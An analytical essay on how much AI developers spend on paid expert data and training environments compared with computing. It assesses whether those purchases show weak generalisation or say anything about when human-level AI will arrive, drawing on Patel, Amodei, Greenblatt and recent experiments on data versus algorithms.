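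The second $19 billion figure is a forecast for 2026 and covers only computing. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI expected to spend a little over $9 billion on training that year and up to $19 billion the next, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. Barber and Denain rely on a projection of the same size. Treating the audited $19 billion as computing spending overstates what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025 by about 80%, unless it also spent heavily on research computing from suppliers other than Microsoft.

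The forecast is also out of date. By early 2026, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training that year and around $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*.

This strengthens Barber and Denain's judgement. They compared the $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments with OpenAI's $19 billion, while allowing for Anthropic's smaller size. The ratio is about 5%, or 3% with the newer forecast. The $1 billion is also about 5% of the $18.8 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. It would be a larger share of Anthropic's spending on research computing alone, because the $18.8 billion includes the cost of serving customers.

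### Expert data as a share of the bill

OpenAI hasn't published what it spent on expert data in 2025, so any share has to start from an assumption. A low one is $250 million. A high one is $1 billion, which would be between a quarter and a third of everything the vendors took in that year. For final runs, the table applies the 2024 share of 9.6% to OpenAI's payments to Microsoft:

| OpenAI's costs in 2025 | Amount | Share with $250 million of expert data | Share with $1 billion of expert data |
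|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | about $1.0 billion | 25% | 98% |
| Research computing from Microsoft | $10.6 billion | 2.4% | 9.4% |
| All research and development | $19.2 billion | 1.3% | 5.2% |

The ratio of expert data spending to other spending varies by a factor of almost 20 depending on which other spending is used, and by a factor of four depending on the estimate of OpenAI's data bill. Even at the high estimate, expert data costs slightly less than the final training runs. To reach Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1, OpenAI would have had to spend about $3.2 billion on human data in 2025, roughly the revenue of the entire human-data industry.

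The share for all developers in 2026 takes more guesswork. Developers are probably spending $3.5 billion to $6 billion on expert data through vendors. The denominator here combines spending by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI plans to spend $32 billion on training. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, so its total for the year would be about $28.7 billion if the fourth quarter is the same. If half of that is for research, the two companies together spend about $46 billion on training and research.

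The high estimate sets the whole industry's expert data against the research computing of these two companies alone:

$$\frac{\$6\text{ billion}}{\$46\text{ billion}} \approx 13\%$$

This is generous to data, because Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers buy some of it and their computing isn't in the denominator. The low estimate assumes that they spend as much on research computing as OpenAI and Anthropic combined:

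$$\frac{\$3.5\text{ billion}}{\$92\text{ billion}} \approx 4\%$$

Adding another $1 billion for environments, some of which the expert-data total already includes, would raise the high estimate to about 15%. A developer therefore probably spends between 4 and 15 cents on experts and environments for each dollar of research computing. That is a small part of the budget, but large enough that a developer who thought the data useless would surely have noticed the expense.

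Spending on data is also hard to separate from spending on computing. Denain and Wu count the computing used to generate synthetic data as research computing. If a developer has a model write example memos instead of paying lawyers to write them, its data bill falls and its computing bill rises, although it is still paying for example memos.

### Growth since 2024

In 2025, it was reasonable to guess that spending on data was growing about as fast as spending on computing, three- or fourfold a year, but from a much lower base. If so, expert data would keep its share of the budget as developers grew. Later figures fit the guess fairly well for computing but badly for data.

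| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Growth, 2024–25 | Growth, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendors' gross revenue | $2.2–2.5 billion | $3–4 billion | $5.4–6.5 billion, estimated | 1.2–1.8 times | 1.4–2.2 times |
| OpenAI's research computing | $5 billion | $10.6 billion, Microsoft only | $32 billion, forecast | 2.1 times | 3 times |
| OpenAI's research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion | not known | 2.5 times | not known |
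| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, January to September | not known | $4.4 billion | $18.8 billion | not known | 4.3 times |

OpenAI's total spending on computing, including serving customers, is also set to triple in 2026, to about $50 billion, according to Epoch AI. Growth in Anthropic's spending is speeding up. Its computing and infrastructure cost 3.8 times as much in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting the half-year totals from the nine-month totals gives a factor of 4.8 for the third quarter. Much of that is probably for serving customers, since Anthropic's revenue grew even faster.

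Data vendors' revenue hasn't tripled in either year. The 2026 total covers more vendors than the 2024 total, so comparing them, if anything, exaggerates the growth. Even if Surge took in a billion dollars more in 2026 than the estimate allows, the total would have grown at most 2.5-fold, and developers' own teams of experts would have to be very large to make up the difference.

The impression of faster growth comes from looking at the most successful companies. Mercor's revenue will probably be between four and five times its 2025 level, but part of that growth came from business that Scale lost. Spending on environments has grown much faster than spending on expert data, but it started from almost nothing.

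Zhu and Kang expected data costs to keep growing rapidly while the growth of computing costs might slow. So far, spending on expert data has risen each year, but spending on computing has risen faster. In 2024 the data vendors' combined revenue was nearly half of what OpenAI spent on research computing, and in 2026 it will be about a fifth if OpenAI spends what it plans to.

### The writing that developers didn't pay for

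These shares leave out most of the human work in a language model, because developers did not pay for it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write as much text from scratch as was used to pretrain 64 models released between 2016 and 2024.

They deliberately chose low numbers. Their writers produce 30 words a minute, about the speed of a slow typist who never stops to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

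$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{number of words}}{30 \times 60} \times \$3.85$$

The training costs came from existing estimates of hardware and energy for each model, and in some cases staff pay. The estimated cost of the text was higher than the cost of training for all 64 models, usually 10 to 1,000 times as high. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1.

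The DeepSeek result is easy to reproduce approximately. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so 14.8 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words. Typing them would take 6.2 billion hours and cost about $24 billion, at an hourly wage less than a twentieth of what Mercor's experts earn. The cost for this one model's training text is four times the highest estimate of what all developers are spending on expert data in 2026.

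The method greatly underestimates what good writing costs to produce. It values the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, whereas the publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing. But it probably overestimates what a developer would pay, because it prices spam at the same rate per word as a textbook, and a developer who had to pay for every word would buy far fewer. Kandpal and Raffel cite research in which models trained on the same text four times with little loss of quality, and other work in which small, carefully filtered collections did well. The $24 billion figure is therefore not what the text is worth to DeepSeek, but it does show that the human effort behind pretraining is far greater than the effort developers pay for.

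Kandpal and Raffel want the writers to be paid, and they discuss the objection that a model learns from text much as a person does. In their example, a software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, makes her company's products faster and gets a raise. Few people would say that she owes the blogger a share of the raise. That may be a good argument against paying the writers, but the engineer still depended on the blog post.

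A developer's accounts don't show this kind of dependence. They include the cost of the doctor's warfarin rubric, but nothing for the pharmacists and textbook writers whose free explanations of the drug were probably in the model's pretraining data. Developers pay for what they can't find for free, so their spending is a much better measure of the gaps in the free material than of how much the model depends on human knowledge.

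Spending on computing is a poor measure of a developer's independence from human knowledge, because it includes the chips used for pretraining, in which a model learns from what people have written. A developer can therefore spend little on expert data relative to computing even if its model learned nearly everything from human text.

Some owners of text have begun to charge AI developers for using it. Kandpal and Raffel list licensing deals with companies such as Reddit, The Atlantic and Vox Media. If every website charged, developers' spending on human knowledge would jump, even if their models kept learning from the same pages.

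## The argument that buying skills one by one shows weak generalisation

Some people read developers' purchases as evidence of what the developers themselves expect. If Anthropic thought that its next model would pick up Excel the way a new employee does, why would it pay for a copy of Excel and hundreds of tasks to go with it? The clearest version of this argument comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. (Kourabi's co-author is a different Patel.)

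Patel was puzzled by people who expected human-level AI within a few years and were also excited about scaling up reinforcement learning. Broken into steps, his argument runs:

1. Developers pay to build many specific skills into their models, such as using a web browser or modelling a company's finances in Excel.
2. A model that could learn on the job, as people do, wouldn't need this.
3. Developers know their own models and spend accordingly.
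4. So they expect their models to keep generalising poorly, meaning that the models will do badly on tasks unlike the ones in their training.
5. So human-level AI isn't close.

Patel uses "human-level AI" to mean AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. In December 2025 he expected it in the next decade or two, and he thought models might need another 5 to 10 years to learn on the job as well as people do.

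Patel's best example comes from a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point. A training pipeline for identifying macrophages on one lab's slides wouldn't help with the lab's next small task, whereas a human assistant could start that task once someone explained what to look for.

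### The comparison with expert systems

Patel took part of this argument from Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who is now chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models. In August 2025 Millidge compared paid expert data to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that engineers built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. MYCIN, a well-known expert system from Stanford, had several hundred rules for diagnosing bacterial infections and choosing antibiotics. To cover a new disease, the engineers had to go back to the doctors for more rules.

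Millidge thinks developers are repeating this on a much larger scale, except that experts now supply worked examples for a model to imitate. He concluded that today's models "still lack the critical core of learning" and that covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive. He was fairly cautious about the implications, and moved his forecast for human-level AI only slightly later.

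The comparison fits the way developers buy the work. Vendors recruit specialists to write down what they know, and coverage grows one field at a time. It fits less well afterwards, because MYCIN could only apply the rules it had, whereas a language model can practise on one set of tasks and get better at another, as Wang and colleagues' models did. Much of what developers buy is also graders rather than examples, so the model can find its own method.

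Millidge has since become more optimistic. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel asked three researchers what the most likely technical reason would be if there were still no superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2036. Millidge answered that models might excel at everything people have put into a benchmark or an environment but never properly generalise beyond it. He had worried about this before, but now called it unlikely because researchers already see generalisation from reinforcement learning in practice.

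### Covering skills or widening practice

Both sides agree that developers buy practice in particular skills. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an essay that defends Patel's inference, cites Mechanize's account of its own work, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure in a leading model. The two sides disagree about what developers hope to gain from buying this practice.

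Patel put the question to Anthropic's chief executive in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei answered that Anthropic builds environments "because we want to generalize", not to cover each skill. He compared the environments to the text OpenAI used to train its early models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of writing, while GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of web pages. Amodei remembers giving a model the sizes and prices of some houses and watching it continue the pattern. This was a rough linear regression, which the model had never seen in quite that form. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise more widely too, as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

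If he's right, a developer that expected strong generalisation would buy a long list of unrelated skills. An order for copies of Excel, Salesforce and a hospital records system looks the same whether the buyer wants those three skills or variety.

Reed finds this answer weak. He complains that Patel pressed Amodei several times and Amodei answered each time with an analogy to GPT-2. Developers had by then been scaling up reinforcement learning for more than a year, and Reed thinks they would have shown off strong generalisation if they had it. Reed has a point, because an analogy with pretraining isn't evidence about reinforcement learning, and Anthropic could publish experiments that provide such evidence.

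Some public evidence does support Amodei's view. Wang and colleagues' small models did better on unfamiliar tests as the number of training environments grew, as he describes, but they improved little on the hardest tasks. Patel's first step therefore accurately describes what developers buy, but we can't infer from it whether they have given up on generalisation.

### One skill in every copy

A developer might train Excel skills into a model even if the model could learn them on the job, because every copy would then have them, whereas teaching an accountant Excel trains only one person. Patel raised this point himself in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a 2025 interview with the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. He suggested that developers should be more willing to pay to teach a model than to teach a person, because they can spread the cost over all the copies.

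Some made-up numbers show how strong this effect is. Suppose that $10 million of tasks would make a model good at spreadsheets, and that a model with human-like learning could do without them if an accountant at each firm spent one hour showing it what to do. At $85 an hour, the lessons would cost more than the tasks once about 118,000 firms used the model:

$$\frac{\$10{,}000{,}000}{\$85} \approx 118{,}000$$

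Far more firms than that use spreadsheets. The developer would save its customers money by building the skill into its model, even though the model could learn the skill without this.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that developers buy environments because training on them clearly works, while learning on the fly doesn't work yet. He also asks what would happen to the things a model had learned on the fly when its developer replaced it two months later. A developer that owns a set of tasks can train the next model on them too.

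Bricken also questioned how well people manage without preparation. Someone who has never opened Photoshop would probably look for a demonstration online before editing a photo. Patel replied that models surely get at least that much help with every task, which is hard to deny.

Patel accepts much of the point about copies. In his December essay he agrees that it makes sense to build in common tools like browsers and terminals. But he replies that most jobs also depend on knowledge specific to one company, which models have no reliable way of picking up. An accountant knows, for example, that the finance director wants disputed invoices listed separately, and that one large customer always pays late but never defaults. Training that into a model that everyone uses would be useless, because it's only true at one firm.

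Amodei answered that a model can often read what it needs. Its context window, the text it can take in at once, may hold a million tokens, which would take a person days or weeks to read. A programmer might need six months to learn a large codebase, while a model reads the code and starts work. Patel objected that programmers write most of their knowledge into the code, and that few other jobs leave such a good record. He gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. Mowshowitz thinks a model available in early 2026 could already do most of a video editor's tasks if someone spent those months helping it build up notes.

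Patel is probably right that most jobs need this sort of knowledge and that models are bad at acquiring it. But this makes developers' spending less useful as evidence, because they mostly buy practice in common skills, such as spreadsheets, customer records and ordinary legal memos. A developer would want to build those skills into a model even if it learned well. Patel knows that models struggle with the habits of a single firm because he has tried to give them work at his own, so his evidence for this doesn't depend on what developers buy.

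### Five months to break even

In December Patel argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which makes building in skills pointless, or they won't, which means human-level AI isn't imminent. The argument depends heavily on timing, because a purchase that becomes pointless next year may already have made a good profit by then.

Take an illustrative case, with figures that don't come from any developer. A developer buys $10 million of tasks, and the improved model brings in an extra $2 million a month after the cost of running it. If a better learner makes the tasks worthless after $T$ months, the developer's gain in millions of dollars is

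$$2T - 10$$

| Months until a better learner arrives | Extra income | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4 million | −$6 million |
| 5 | $10 million | 0 |
| 12 | $24 million | +$14 million |
| 36 | $72 million | +$62 million |

A developer should buy the tasks whether it expects the better learner in one year or in ten. At most, then, the purchase shows that the developer doesn't expect the learner in the next five months. It may not show even that, because a developer that thinks the learner is equally likely to arrive in two months or in twelve still earns $4 million on average by buying.

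The break-even point depends on the assumptions. If training and releasing the improved model takes three months, the developer breaks even after eight months instead of five. If the computing for training on the tasks costs as much as the tasks, as Mechanize thinks it should, breaking even takes ten months, or 13 with the delay. If the tasks bring in only $500,000 a month, it takes 20 months even without the delay or the computing costs. But tasks that models generate cheaply could pay for themselves in weeks.

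So a purchase can show what a developer believes about the next few years, but only if it takes that long to pay off. No developer publishes how much revenue a set of tasks brings in, so outsiders can't calculate how long real purchases take to pay off. The illustrative income of an extra $2 million a month isn't wildly optimistic, though. Amodei put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $10 billion at the start of 2026, and $24 million a year is 0.24% of that. Sales would have to rise by more than $24 million to also cover the cost of running the model.

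Douglas and Bricken made the same commercial case in 2025 without the arithmetic. They argued that even if algorithms stopped improving and developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model", it would be worth doing because white-collar salaries add up to so much. In the same conversation, Douglas said that Anthropic would prefer its models to learn on the job, and he expected this to start happening within a year or two. His support for buying the tasks now was consistent with expecting on-the-job learning soon, a combination that Patel's dilemma does not allow for.

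### Spending as a guide to belief

Patel prefers to judge developers by what they buy rather than what they say. This is reasonable, because executives who are raising money benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) that he has reluctantly come to believe AI will automate AI research from end to end. Lambert (2026) writes in *Where I stand on RSI* that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic were rapidly revising their expectations of progress by September 2026. But he also thinks that San Francisco's AI scene amplifies any concern about AI, and he remembers earlier warnings that didn't come true on schedule.

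A developer's purchases also depend on what it would lose by being wrong. Patel asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing, given Amodei's hunch that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was only one to three years away. Amodei explained that a company has to order data centres a year or two ahead. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and at that rate would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic bought computing on that scale and its revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. It therefore buys less than it would if Amodei, its chief executive, were sure of his hunch.

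With training tasks, buying too few is riskier than buying too many. A developer that buys too many wastes some millions of dollars, but one that buys too few may lose its customers to a competitor whose model can handle spreadsheets. Developers probably spend between 4 and 15 cents on expert data and environments for each dollar they spend on research computing. At that price, even a developer that was fairly confident of a breakthrough could buy them in case it was wrong. So the third step in Patel's argument is only partly true. Developers do know their models better than outsiders do, but the same purchases would make sense under many different expectations.

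### Patel's June 2026 essay

Six months later, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel still thought that the data experts sell was extraordinarily specific. His evidence is the job adverts on Mercor's and Surge's websites, which ask for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, write realistic securities filings, or draw up template market research. He says each skill takes hundreds of experts or more, but doesn't give a source. If he's right, and each skill takes at least 200, Mercor's 30,000 or so active experts could cover at most 150 skills at a time. Office work involves far more skills than that, so developers who rely on this kind of data must be hoping for some generalisation.

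He also still thinks models learn very inefficiently. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

Larger models learn more from the same amount of text, so perhaps developers could close the gap by making models bigger. Patel rejects this on the basis of a scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. It gives a model's error in predicting text as

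$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. One part of the error shrinks as the model grows, another shrinks as the data grows, and $E$ always remains. When a developer divides its computing between size and data in the best way, the size part is $\beta/\alpha$ times as large as the data part. An infinitely large model would have no size part at all, so the data part could grow by a factor of $1 + \beta/\alpha$ before the total error was back where it started. With DeepMind's values for the constants, 0.34 for $\alpha$ and 0.28 for $\beta$, the infinitely large model needs this fraction of the original data:

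$$\left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{-1/0.28} \approx 0.12$$

Even an infinitely large model would reduce the 50,000-fold gap by a factor of only about eight, which Patel rounds to ten, leaving it in the thousands.

This is a strong argument about pretraining, but the law doesn't describe how many tasks a trained model needs before it can use Excel. On that question, Patel argues that an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while a pretrained model still needs a lot of new material for each new skill. Amodei agrees that people learn from far less data and calls this a puzzle, though he guesses that it doesn't matter.

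Patel's June essay comes close to Amodei's position on whether weak generalisation matters commercially. Patel concedes that developers can train models to do the common tasks of accountants, analysts and programmers, and that their growing revenue shows how valuable this is. It would never be worth training a person who had to read every public project on GitHub to become a competent programmer, but it can be worth training a model that needs the same preparation, because its developer spreads the cost over billions of sessions. For example, $10 million of tasks costs one cent per session over one billion sessions. Patel writes that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still come out well ahead.

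This concession greatly weakens the December argument. If inefficient training is this profitable, developers have a good reason to buy skills whatever they expect from future models, so their purchases are no longer evidence that they believe models generalise weakly. Patel still claims that some jobs regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. He counts software engineering among them, and says he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026.

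### Automating research first

A developer could also reach human-level AI without first solving on-the-job learning, by training models to do AI research and then having millions of copies work out how to make a model that learns like a person. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible". People have been working on the problem for most of a century, and he didn't see how a model without a child's ability to learn could solve it.

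He added that developers don't act as though this were their plan. Automating a leading AI researcher doesn't require teaching a model how a consultant makes PowerPoint slides. Patel argued that developers wouldn't bother with such training if they thought automated researchers would soon fix the learning problem.

Patel is right that making slides doesn't help with research, but the revenue from it may help pay for research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei told Patel that AI companies need revenue to raise money and buy more computing. Companies that employ consultants are good customers. In his June essay, Patel lists automating white-collar work and automating AI research as separate goals that developers pursue at once. Slide-making tasks that pay for themselves in five months are worth buying even for a developer that expects to automate research in two years.

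Since then, Patel has changed his mind about the plan itself. In Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published that November, he writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and possibly only months. He now expects AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Part of the reason is that models went from barely managing school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that models do best, because researchers can measure whether an idea works. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

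None of these reasons has to do with spending on experts. Patel brought his forecast much closer even though that spending kept growing throughout 2026. If the spending were good evidence that human-level AI is far away, he should have moved his forecast later.

Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. But he no longer assumes that a model needs to learn well on the job before it can help to invent one that does. Automated researchers could test new learning methods by measuring how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen, for instance, even if they would be slow to master the game themselves. A method that works on the game may work elsewhere, just as researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language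 models, for translation and then found that it could also generate images.

Reed doubts that this would be enough. He argues that the necessary data doesn't exist for most jobs, so even a model that learned a thousand times as efficiently would have nothing to learn from. Programmers left a record of their work online, but, as he puts it, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of startup funding). He expects developers to get such data only by using models in the real economy. Automated researchers confined to a data centre would improve their test scores but couldn't tell whether anything else had improved.

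Patel answers a similar objection by arguing that better data has mostly come from AI researchers rather than from experts in other fields. He cites Patel and Han (2026), *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, and notes that public collections of training text improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data. But that study deals with pretraining and fairly easy tests, and better filtering won't produce a lawyer's rubric or show whether a negotiation would have succeeded.

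*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, takes a position between the two. It accepts that early automated researchers will probably generalise worse and learn less efficiently than people, and that a shortage of human data will slow them down. But if the shortage makes every stage of progress take about 50% longer, progress can still speed up. For example, three stages that would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months would take 18, 12 and 7.5, or about three years in total instead of two.

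Reed's objection is strongest for skills that only the real world can test, such as raising money or running a company. It is weaker for the learning method itself, because people starting a new job also have no data about it and usually manage. If Reed is right, developers may keep paying for human data long after they have automated their own research, and their spending would be an even poorer guide to when that automation happens.

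### What survives

Patel's conclusion about present models is sound. They need far more practice than people do to learn a skill, and they are bad at picking up how a particular workplace does things. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said much the same in Patel's September discussion. He observed that people are amazed by each new model, but after a month or so it starts to feel dumb because its weakest abilities slow down the rest of the work. The evidence for this conclusion comes mainly from how the models behave, and the purchases are consistent with it but add little support.

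Developers' spending supports only a much weaker conclusion about their beliefs. They evidently don't expect a new kind of learner to make their purchases worthless before they have earned the money back. For ordinary tasks that could take months, but Patel's argument works only if it takes many years.

The argument doesn't support its conclusion about the date of human-level AI. People who know this market well still disagree about the date, as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks, sees a chance of around 20% that an explosion in AI progress will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts, puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence next year.

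## Whether paid expert data drives AI progress

Developers can misjudge the value of the data they buy. They might pay lawyers for rubrics that barely change a model, or spend too little on data that would change it a lot. Patel's argument doesn't establish that purchases show exactly what developers believe. Even if they did, we would still have to work out how fast models would have improved without the experts.

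### Better algorithms or better data

Forecasters often split AI progress into more computing and algorithmic progress, their usual name for everything that lets a developer reach the same ability with less computing. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does far better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, although training each took about the same amount of computing. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI calculates that the computing needed for a given MMLU score has fallen two- to fivefold a year.

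Millidge thinks "algorithmic" is a misleading word for this progress, because a large part of it comes from better data. His main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. He says the two have practically the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 is vastly better. He attributes the difference almost entirely to Qwen3's data, which is bigger and much closer to the tasks that developers test. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, so it would probably do better on questions about obscure old forum posts, but nobody tests for that. Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

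Some of Qwen3's lead is ordinary scaling, because a bigger dataset also takes more computing to train on. Millidge cites the revenue of Scale and Surge, about $1 billion each at the time, as a sign of how much effort goes into data, but most of the data he describes doesn't come from paid experts. A developer can filter web pages, or have a model write mathematics questions, without paying a doctor or a lawyer. Millidge could therefore be right about data in general even if paid experts contribute little.

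### Experiments that change one and not the other

Millidge suggested testing this directly by training a 2022 and a 2025 model design, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with the same amount of computing. Patel and Han have since run a similar experiment, and the results came out on 8 September 2026.

The researchers took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models from scratch using different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest text was OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was UltraFineWeb, which starts from scrapes of the whole web and uses a classifier to pick the pages most likely to improve a model. The researchers scored every model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple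 choice.

At their largest computing budget, the newest data let a model match the old score with 12 times less computing, and the newest recipe with 3.7 times less. Because these gains multiply, it makes sense to compare their logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 12}{\ln 12 + \ln 3.7} \approx 0.66$$

So data accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, and Millidge would have won his bet at this scale. The exact split is uncertain, though. Patel and Han conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding them up explains 88% of the variation in scores. If they were fully independent, the newest recipe and data together should give a 44-fold saving. The joint saving was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years.

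The models were also tiny. The largest runs used $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare for low-quality data, while much of the work on model design went into stopping very large runs from breaking. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a new design saves a factor of 1.1 in a run of $10^{20}$ operations and a factor of 4 in a run of $10^{25}$, so a small experiment would miss most of its value.

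Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached nearly the opposite result by studying changes in algorithms. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000. They could explain a factor of 6,930 with specific changes, which leaves a factor of only about 3 for everything else, including data. Most of the explained gain came from the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer and from the 2022 correction to how developers balance model size against data. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 6.3-fold at $10^{15}$ operations to 26-fold at $3 \times 10^{16}$.

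These two results conflict less than they seem. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison starts after the biggest design change. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict text, but better data may mainly improve test scores. They also had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI's newsletter calls heroic.

A third comparison comes from nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, splits this 600-fold saving into cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, better use of the chips, and better data:

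$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600$$

The 8 for data is a guess, but a plausible one, since nanochat trains on carefully selected educational web pages.

None of these comparisons tested paid expert data, though Patel and Han's comparison shows that data can improve a lot even when developers commission none of it.

### Greenblatt's $100 million

In August 2026, Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on expert-made data had stayed fixed at about $100 million a year. A year's progress would then take at most 16 months.

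This is a judgement, not the output of a model, and it is about spending less on experts rather than doing without them. A developer pays about $127 for an hour of an average Mercor expert's time, so $100 million buys about 790,000 hours, or nearly 400 people working full time for a year.

His first reason is that developers spend much more on researchers, and especially on computing for experiments, than on data. On Patel's podcast, in *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, Greenblatt estimated that they spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. That is 5 to 10 cents on data for each dollar of computing, within the range of 4 to 15 cents estimated earlier. Patel agreed that they spend far more on computing, but said this was partly because it's easier to buy more computing than more data. He added that the economy would stop without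 oil, even though oil is only 1.5% of GDP.

Greenblatt pointed out that Patel had just argued from prices himself, citing a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize as evidence of how much developers value expert data. By that standard, computing matters far more than expert data.

Greenblatt is right about the inconsistency, but the oil comparison is still a good one. A small share of the budget tells us that a small cut would do little harm. It tells us much less about a large cut. A standard formula from economics shows why. If a developer divides its budget sensibly and can partly make up for missing data with other things, then capping data at $100 million changes the speed of progress by roughly

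$$\frac{\text{new speed}}{\text{old speed}} = \left(\frac{100}{S}\right)^{a}$$

where $S$ is what the developer spent on data before, in millions of dollars, and $a$ is data's share of the research budget. Using the low and high guesses for OpenAI's data bill in 2025, and shares of 4% and 13%:

| Spending before the cap | Slowdown if data is 4% of the budget | Slowdown if data is 13% of the budget |
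|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 4% | 11% |
| $1 billion | 9% | 26% |

Greenblatt's "less than 25%" is about what one would estimate from budgets alone. But if every step of progress needs a fixed amount of expert work that nothing can replace, cutting spending from $1 billion to $100 million would slow progress by 90%. Financial accounts don't show which case is closer to the truth, because that depends on how easily developers can replace experts.

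### What could replace them

Greenblatt thinks expert data is fairly easy to replace. He distinguishes buying data from researching how to make it. He counts improving a filter for web pages as research, and the person doing it needs to understand almost none of the pages. Similarly, he thinks training environments are much better than in 2024 mostly because developers have learned which ones to build and models now do much of the building. He told Patel that undoing the last two doublings of expert data, which would leave a quarter of it, wouldn't make a huge difference.

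Patel answered that making GPT-3.5 a better programmer in 2022 would have been very difficult without human experts. He's probably right, but his example removes all the experts, while Greenblatt's leaves $100 million worth of them every year. GPT-3.5 also couldn't have built environments for its successor, whereas GPT-5 built a thousand buggy but useful ones for Wang and colleagues.

OpenAI doesn't seem to think models can simply replace its contractors. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that the company has thousands of contractors and has dismissed several for using AI to do the work. If OpenAI had wanted a model's answers, it could have generated them itself for much less. But this is only evidence of what OpenAI believes, and the contractors may have cheated because a model's answers were good enough to pass.

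Forethought gives a more general reason to expect that replacing experts will get harder. So far, developers have mostly improved data by extracting what people already know, for example by filtering out bad text or paying former bankers to build financial models. Once the data matches the best work people can produce, improving it further requires models to produce something better than anything in their training data. Forethought concedes that data in many areas has been getting close to that level for a while, and that if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

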